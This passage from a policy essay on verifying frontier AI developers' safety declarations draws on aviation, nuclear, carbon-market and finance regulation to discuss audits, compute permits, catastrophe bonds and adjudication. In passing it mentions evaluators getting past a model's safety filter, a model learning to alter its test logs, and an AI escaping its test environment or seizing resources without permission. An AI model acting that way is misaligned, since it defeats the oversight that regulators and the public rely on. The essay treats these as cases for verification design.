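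The evaluators, however, cannot judge whether the 18 answers would help anyone in a laboratory, so the core staff send the answers to the biologists, who find that 14 are general information and four would solve a practical problem. The core staff also ask the evaluators to review the trial. The evaluators notice that the success rate was 10 percentage points higher with the model, but that with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +34 points. The trial did not detect a benefit, but it could easily have missed a large one. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 170 people in each group.

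The core staff can now write a finding that the evidence does not support the declaration as the developer worded it. The filter fails against a known kind of attack, a few of the resulting answers are useful, and the trial was too small to rule out substantial help for ordinary beginners. Neither team would have reached this finding alone. If one team still disagrees, the staff record its objection and the evidence for it. The finding leaves open how much help would be too much.

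This procedure works only if the core staff include somebody who understands the biology and somebody who understands the testing. Otherwise the staff might choose a midpoint between the reports or trust the more confident team. The contracts should also give the body the transcripts, software and scoring notes, so that it can repeat the attack on the next developer's model.

Evaluation also takes time that evaluators rarely get. SecureBio reported in its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model that OpenAI had agreed to five business days and provided four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

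### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aircraft regulation depends heavily on manufacturers' knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of companies such as Boeing act on its behalf, for example by confirming that part of a design meets the rules. Before 2009, the FAA itself appointed these employees at Boeing. Under the new system, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

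In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had made it much more powerful during development.

A joint review of the 737 MAX's certification by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. Boeing had spread information about the system across several documents. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA also failed to pass some of what it knew to the right people. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the engineers responsible for certification said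 they did not.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee also found a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

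An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and defending delegation as a necessary part of it. The FAA's acting head had told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The inquiries' findings are partly compatible, because a regulator can follow its procedure correctly and still not understand the system it is approving.

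In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for this role, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. It also required the FAA to review certain assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical systems. These rules helped only partly. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

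Unlike in this arrangement, staff seconded to an AI verifier would work under the verifier's managers. But they too would depend on the developer for their future pay, and the verifier might depend on them to point out what was important. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it measures. Developers can explain their systems and suggest tests, but the verifier needs enough knowledge of its own to choose different tests.

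Britain may face a milder form of this dependence in biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a government biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is up to twice the £100 million the government is spending on the new laboratory at the centre of the programme. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI and may not assess either company, but if it does, it should be able to continue its work without their credits.

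### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets detailed knowledge of each plant without borrowing the operator's staff. It normally stations at least two of its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power site. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, read its records and attend its meetings, so they can notice gradual changes that a visitor would miss.

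The NRC's resident inspectors may stay at one site for up to seven years and may not own shares in the company they inspect. Managers at the NRC's regional office supervise them, and specialists from that office visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection, so the NRC does not depend on one person's opinion of a plant.

Some evidence supports rotation. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Better-trained teams reported more violations, and auditors reported fewer if they had audited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so some factories may have improved between visits, but the pattern is what one would expect if familiarity made auditors more lenient.

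Inspectors on site can still overlook a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office found that NRC inspectors knew of some signs of the leak but did not recognise their importance. The inspectors needed better training in this kind of corrosion, and a shorter posting would not have provided it.

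An AI verifier could place resident inspectors inside developers, much as Anthropic now hosts embedded outside evaluators. Unlike in that arrangement, the body would employ the inspectors and decide when they moved. A seven-year posting would probably be too long, since a developer may replace its models and much of its software several times in that time. Two years, with a few months' overlap between inspectors, might be a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested it for AI.

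Another difficulty is that an inspector who moves directly from one frontier developer to a competitor would arrive knowing the first company's trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues mention that companies may worry about information spreading through a shared auditor. The body could give inspectors a period at headquarters between postings, where they would record what they had learned about checking methods but not the company's technical secrets.

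### One method for every developer

A central body can use what it finds at one company to examine the others. If a model at one developer learns to alter its test logs, the body can check the other developers for the same behaviour within days. Separate auditors might each have to discover the problem themselves, especially if their contracts prevent them from sharing information.

The body may also grow too attached to a method that has worked before. An American housing regulator did this before the 2008 financial crisis. From 2002 it used a statistical stress test to decide how much capital the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed to survive a fall in house prices. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's specification or parameters while the test was in force, and that the fall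 in house prices it assumed was too mild. As a result, the test greatly underestimated losses. The government had to take over the two companies in September 2008.

An outdated method would be at least as dangerous in AI. UK AISI has warned that tests with a small computing budget can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a central verifier gave every model the same inadequate budget, its results would be easy to compare but would all understate the risk.

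Different experts can reach different answers from the same evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A body that had hired only one team would not have known how much the answer depended on that team's choices. The experiment supports commissioning a second analysis when a ruling depends heavily on method, though it offers no way to decide which analysis to believe.

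Brundage and colleagues would standardise the steps of an audit and the criteria for sufficient evidence, but let auditors choose their own measures and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. This keeps some variety but makes scores harder to compare. A central body could run one fixed test on every model for comparison and pay outside teams to look for what that test misses. It should also set a date for reviewing the fixed test, because the housing regulator's model stayed in use for years without an update.

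The body would have to give these outside teams real access and publish what they found, including results that embarrassed its own staff. UK AISI already has more than £15 million in grants for outside research. It could spend part of that on teams whose only task was to find dangerous abilities that its own tests had failed to detect.

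## Who makes the final determination

A body that has examined a developer's records usually knows the case better than anyone else outside the company. A government could therefore let it make the final ruling too, with power to fine the developer, cancel its permits or stop a training run. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a similar arrangement, in which one independent body has statutory authority to set and enforce standards. Nuclear inspectors and the auditors of carbon projects, by contrast, send their findings to a board, which decides how to respond.

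### Combining verification and decision

Speed is the main reason for one body to both audit declarations and make the final determination. A separate decision-maker has to read the file, find its own experts and hear the developer again, and a safety finding can go out of date in the meantime. A combined body also keeps a single record. With two bodies, a developer could save its best evidence for the second, which would then have to rule on facts no auditor had checked.

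The main objection is that people find it hard to judge their own work. An official who has spent two months building a case that a developer understated its compute will be reluctant to conclude that the case was weak. The US Federal Trade Commission both brings cases and rules on some of them. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then one of its commissioners, pointed out that for almost 20 years the Commission had sided with its own staff in every competition case appealed to it from its in-house judges. The staff may have brought only strong cases, but a company that knows this record has little reason to expect a fair hearing.

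When the same body verifies declarations and sets penalties, its mistakes are harder to correct, and a developer that gained influence over it would control both the finding and the penalty.

A second decision-maker does not automatically reduce errors. Suppose a verifier gets 10% of contested cases wrong. A separate panel that catches half of these errors, but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct findings, reduces the error rate to 6.8%. If the panel catches only a fifth of the errors, the rate falls only to 9.8%, and so small an improvement would hardly justify the delay. The panel therefore needs members who understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the verifier for good reasons.

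Courts have allowed one body to both investigate and decide cases, within limits. The US Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that an agency does not violate due process merely by investigating a case and then deciding it. But in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) it ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An American AI verifier might be able to withdraw a developer's permit itself but need a court to fine the developer for a fraudulent declaration. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights let a competition authority investigate and fine a company because a court could review the whole decision.

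### A dispute over compute permits

Christoph's permit scheme would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards would inform a risk multiplier:

permits owed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, but he does not say who would resolve a dispute.

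Suppose the developer of the 50,000-chip run in the earlier example declares 0.97 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on 25% utilisation, and claims a multiplier of 0.8 for its strong safeguards. An auditor finds that utilisation was 40%, and evaluators who got past the safeguards recommend a multiplier of 1.1. Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so 0.8 and 1.1 are only illustrations.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Risk multiplier | Permits owed (FLOP) |
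|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 0.97 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 | 0.78 × 10²⁶ |
| Found | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 | 1.71 × 10²⁶ |

The developer is short of permits for 0.93 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of this gap comes from measurement and part from judgement. (The calculations use unrounded compute figures.)

| Source of the gap | Calculation (× 10²⁶) | Extra permits (× 10²⁶) | Who could rule on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher compute, at the declared multiplier | 0.583 × 0.8 | 0.47 | A technical examiner who can recompute part of the run |
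| Higher multiplier, at the declared compute | 0.972 × 0.3 | 0.29 | A panel of safety experts applying a published scale |
| Higher multiplier on the extra compute | 0.583 × 0.3 | 0.17 | Nobody separately, since it follows from the other two rulings |

The order of the rulings changes how much each one accounts for. If the examiner settles the compute first, the safety panel's choice between 0.8 and 1.1 accounts for 0.47 × 10²⁶, because the multiplier applies to the larger total. If the panel goes first, its choice accounts for 0.29 × 10²⁶ and the examiner's for 0.64 × 10²⁶. The total is the same either way, but it makes sense to start with the compute because the evidence for it is firmer.

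Part of the compute dispute may be about the counting rules, such as whether an experiment belongs in the total. Whoever wrote the rules should decide that part, not the examiner.

The multiplier is the part most exposed to pressure. If permits for 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, lowering the multiplier from 1.1 to 0.8 would save the developer $47 million on this one run. That is many times the cost of an audit, and back-checks alone would probably not deter someone from accepting a share of the savings. The evaluators should therefore report which attacks the safeguards withstood, and a separate panel should convert the result into a multiplier, using a scale the regulator published before the tests.

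A similar problem arises in a different permit scheme, for using AI models rather than training them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes that a governing body give each company free allowances based on its output, an efficiency benchmark and a company-specific "assistance factor". The body could lower this factor to punish an earlier violation or monopolistic behaviour. The framework covers setting, distributing and trading the allowances, but includes no step for a company to contest its factor.

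The regulator can correct a shortfall without proving that anyone lied. In the EU's carbon market, a company that hands in too few allowances pays a fine of €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still has to hand in the missing allowances. The regulator could likewise require an AI developer to buy the missing permits whether it had made a mistake or cheated, and reserve much larger fines for proven dishonesty.

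Holding enough permits should not guarantee a developer the right to release its model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a measure of risk to be used directly in high-stakes decisions. A small but dangerous model trained with 0.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and given a multiplier of 1.1 would need permits for only 0.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A much safer model trained with 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP and given a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone would still have to decide separately whether the dangerous model was safe enough to use.

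### When a catastrophe bond pays

A catastrophe bond's payout depends on a ruling about whether a defined disaster has happened. In the version AI Frontiers describes, investors put money into a separate legal entity, and an AI developer pays them a yearly return. If the disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to cover the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

The essay assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want an additional four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk. The developer's yearly payment would therefore be 10% to 14% of the money held. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Developers that an independent index rated as having weaker safety practices would pay more, so a safety assessment would affect the price long before any disaster.

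Everyone has to agree in advance on the trigger, the condition that releases the money. A court judgement is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows a quick payout, but the measurement may not match the harm. A third option is to pay when industry-wide losses from AI pass a set level. Nobody then has to identify the company responsible, but careful developers help pay for careless ones' failures.

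The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, show how a measurable trigger can miss a disaster. They would pay out for Ebola only if at least 20 people died in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without meeting that condition, so the bonds did not pay.

The parties' interests also differ from those in a compute dispute. A developer normally wants the verifier to find nothing wrong, but if its bond covers damage it would otherwise have to pay for, it benefits from a finding that a catastrophe occurred. The bond's investors want the opposite finding because they would lose their money if a catastrophe were confirmed. A verifier chosen by either side would therefore have a conflict of interest.

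AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow once someone detects a specified technical failure, and paying it out after a court confirms liability. This division of work is sensible because a technical verifier could establish within days that, for example, a model had broken out of its test environment, and leave a court to decide who was to blame. Victims would still have to wait for the court, although part of the money could go to emergency costs sooner.

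### How other boards decide

Boards in finance, climate policy and nuclear inspection already make binding or highly consequential rulings on technical questions. Their rules for voting and appeals differ.

| Board | Who gathers the evidence | Who decides | Votes needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISDA's determinations committees | Market participants submit public information | Up to ten dealers and five investors | 80% on whether a credit event occurred; otherwise the question goes to three outside reviewers | No further appeal under the committees' rules |
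| Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) | Private auditors that the project hires | Ten members from different groups of countries | Consensus if possible, otherwise three quarters of those voting | No independent appeal body |
| Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency's inspectors | 35 governments | A simple majority of those voting, on most matters | Standard agreements exclude the Board's findings on possible diversion from arbitration |

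Committees associated with the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) rule on credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In early March 2012, a committee ruled that Greece's planned debt restructuring had not yet triggered these contracts. On 9 March, after Greece forced reluctant bondholders to take part, the committee ruled that the contracts had been triggered, and their sellers owed about $2.5 billion.

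The members of such a committee may gain or lose money from a ruling. The 80% rule provides some protection, since ten dealers on a 15-member committee have only 67% of the votes and cannot win without investors. A similar committee of developers', investors' and potential victims' representatives could decide whether an AI catastrophe bond should pay. However, ISDA's committees decide whether public facts fit a contract and don't investigate secret facts, so an AI committee would first need a verifier to establish what had happened inside the company.

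The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave climate projects in developing countries credits for reducing emissions. Project developers hired private auditors, and a central board approved the auditors and issued the credits. The board issued credits automatically 15 days after a request unless a government involved in the project or at least three board members asked for a review. The review could consider only fraud, misconduct or incompetence by the auditor.

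This prevented delays in most cases, but it made the board depend heavily on the auditors. In a study for the European Commission, Cames and colleagues (2016) concluded that 85% of the projects they examined were unlikely to have produced reductions that were both additional and not overstated. Much of the difficulty was in judging what would have happened without the credits. An auditor could measure the gas a project captured, but could not observe whether the owner would have captured it anyway. An AI board that issued safety certificates automatically would have the same weakness, because the hardest judgement would receive the least attention. Automatic approval is more suitable for compute figures that match independent records.

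Governments discussed an appeals body for the CDM for years without agreeing on one. The supervisory body for the CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement adopted an appeals procedure in 2024.

### Inspectors and a political board

The IAEA separates fact-finding from the final decision more clearly. Before a case reaches the Board, the agency can ask the country for clarification, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the process described in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors who find non-compliance should report it to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board should then make a formal finding, tell the country to correct the problem and report the case to the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can suspend its own assistance, according to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre, but only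 the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

Politics affects this process in practice, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes it as straightforward and automatic in theory. The agency reported in November 2003 that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. European governments were negotiating with Iran during most of that time. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that the Director General also has considerable discretion over what to report to the Board. A verifier with the same discretion could prevent a ruling by not forwarding the case, so an AI regime should require its verifier to forward every serious finding.

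In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. UN Geneva (2025) reported that inspectors had been unable to determine whether Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. The Board did not need to settle that question because, according to the text published by MyJoyOnline, its finding rested on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Similarly, if an AI developer refuses to explain gaps in its training logs, a panel may be able to rule that it broke its duty to keep and provide records, even if nobody can establish how much compute it used.

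The finding did not restore the inspectors' access. Israeli and US attacks later that month damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and a year later Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections when the Board passed another resolution in November 2025. In 2026, more than a year after the finding, the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report the breach to the Security Council. Reporting it required a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

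A separate political board may let inspectors keep a reputation for neutrality, because governments take responsibility for the vote. But governments can also delay a finding to protect an ally or a negotiation. Countries that host frontier developers would have similar reasons to delay if they sat on an AI board. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* defends the IAEA against critics who call it a failure, citing its success in building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. That defence is reasonable, but it supports the agency's inspections more than the speed of its rulings.

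*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a technical body monitor AI chips and training runs, and an Executive Council of governments decide whether a country had violated the treaty. The technical body could take some urgent steps itself. It could pause a training run that showed worrying signs, and its head could change some limits immediately, though a change would need the Council's approval to last more than 30 days.

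The treaty would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The short deadlines are meant to persuade other countries to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, possibly by sabotage or military force.

The voting rule could defeat this purpose. A surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus, so a Council member could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead by default unless three quarters of its Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That default would be safer for a mutual promise to slow AI development. Starting an inspection should require much less agreement than ruling that a country has broken its promise.

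### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission investigates and decides, and the EU courts can review its decisions. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when a provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

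The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. It can also make a provider's own promises binding, which may solve a problem without a long dispute.

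A provider has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. The courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When they review a complex technical assessment, they check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion, but they usually allow the Commission some discretion.

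This arrangement provides real review, but it can be extremely slow. In May 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the General Court annulled the fine in January 2022. A company can eventually recover a fine, but if the Commission wrongly keeps an AI model off the market for even a year, competitors will probably have released better models by the time the provider wins in court.

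### A staged procedure

A national regime could be faster than this and still separate the investigators from the people who decide. One institution could employ the verifiers and house a decision panel whose members serve fixed terms, take no part in investigations and are independent of the head of verification. American law already bars an agency's investigators from advising on the decision in many formal hearings, although it exempts the agency's heads.

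The following deadlines are a suggestion for a case in which the verifier has finished collecting evidence.

| Stage | Who acts | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft finding | The verifier | Day 0 | The developer receives the finding, the calculations, the main evidence and the range of uncertainty |
| Right of reply | The developer | Day 14 | It can correct facts, challenge the method and add evidence |
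| Determination | A panel of three or five | Day 28 | The panel rules by majority and publishes its reasons and any dissent, without dangerous details |
| Appeal | A specialist tribunal | Filed by day 42, decided by day 72 | The tribunal checks the law, the procedure and whether the evidence supports the ruling |

The right of reply lasts about ten working days, which is what the AI Act's procedural rules normally guarantee. A longer period would help with difficult safety arguments, but the determination might then come too late to be useful. The deadlines should pause if the developer withholds records, since it could otherwise gain from delay.

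Some dangers require action in less than 28 days. The head of verification should be able to order a temporary measure, such as pausing a training run or turning off a risky feature, after giving the developer 36 hours to respond. In an emergency, the order could take effect before the developer responds. The panel would have to confirm the order within seven days, and it would expire on day 30 unless the panel had ruled against the developer by then. The expiry date gives the institution a reason to finish on time and prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent without a ruling.

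On appeal, the developer should not be able to introduce evidence it could have provided earlier. This would preserve much of the advantage of a single record. The tribunal would need its own technical adviser and could order a second auditor to repeat one decisive calculation, but it should not redo the whole audit. Ordinary courts could still hear appeals on points of law. The developer should have to pay for missing permits during an appeal, because it can get the money back if it wins. If a restriction could destroy a product's value, the tribunal should decide within days whether to suspend the restriction.

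### The burden of proof

The developer should have to prove the figures in its declaration, because it holds the records, while the verifier should have to prove dishonesty. In the permit case, a developer that cannot document 25% utilisation would owe permits based on the auditor's best-supported figure. To fine it for lying, the panel would need further evidence, such as a higher internal estimate that the company knew about.

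How sure the panel needs to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability of a violation, M the cost of missing a real one and W the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent developer, acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

or, put differently, when p is greater than W / (W + M). Suppose an unnecessary two-week pause would cost $50 million, and failing to pause a dangerous run would cost $500 million. The pause is then justified if the probability of a violation is above about 9%. If wrongly branding a company a liar would do three times as much damage as letting a liar escape, the panel should be more than 75% sure. Nobody can estimate such costs exactly, but lawmakers can use the comparison to set a low standard for a short pause and a high one for a finding of fraud.

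### When the evidence is inconclusive

The panel may still be unable to decide. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses for a verifier with ambiguous evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification. It can then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more of the work done there, and ask for more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, it can demand that the developer shut down some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.

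A panel can also rule on the part of a case that is already clear. Suppose the auditor can establish only that utilisation was between 35% and 40%. Even at the lower figure, the developer used 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the panel can rule that the run needed authorisation. At the developer's own multiplier of 0.8, it owes permits for at least 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to surrender permits for another 0.31 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once and put permits for the remaining 0.62 × 10²⁶ into escrow until the panel had settled the utilisation and the multiplier.

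A safety claim usually cannot be judged simply true or false. If a test is too weak to show whether a model is dangerous, the panel should record the declaration as unproven rather than false. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could then require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising a release. If the model is already in use, the panel could allow low-risk uses to continue for a fixed period and restrict the capability in doubt.

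Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, which could stop a developer or state from hiding a large violation inside many small, ambiguous ones. These may make sense between rival states that have no court above them, but in a domestic regime they would mean fining companies that may have done nothing wrong. If there were repeated gaps in the evidence, it would be better to require the developer to keep more detailed records and penalise it for failing to do so.
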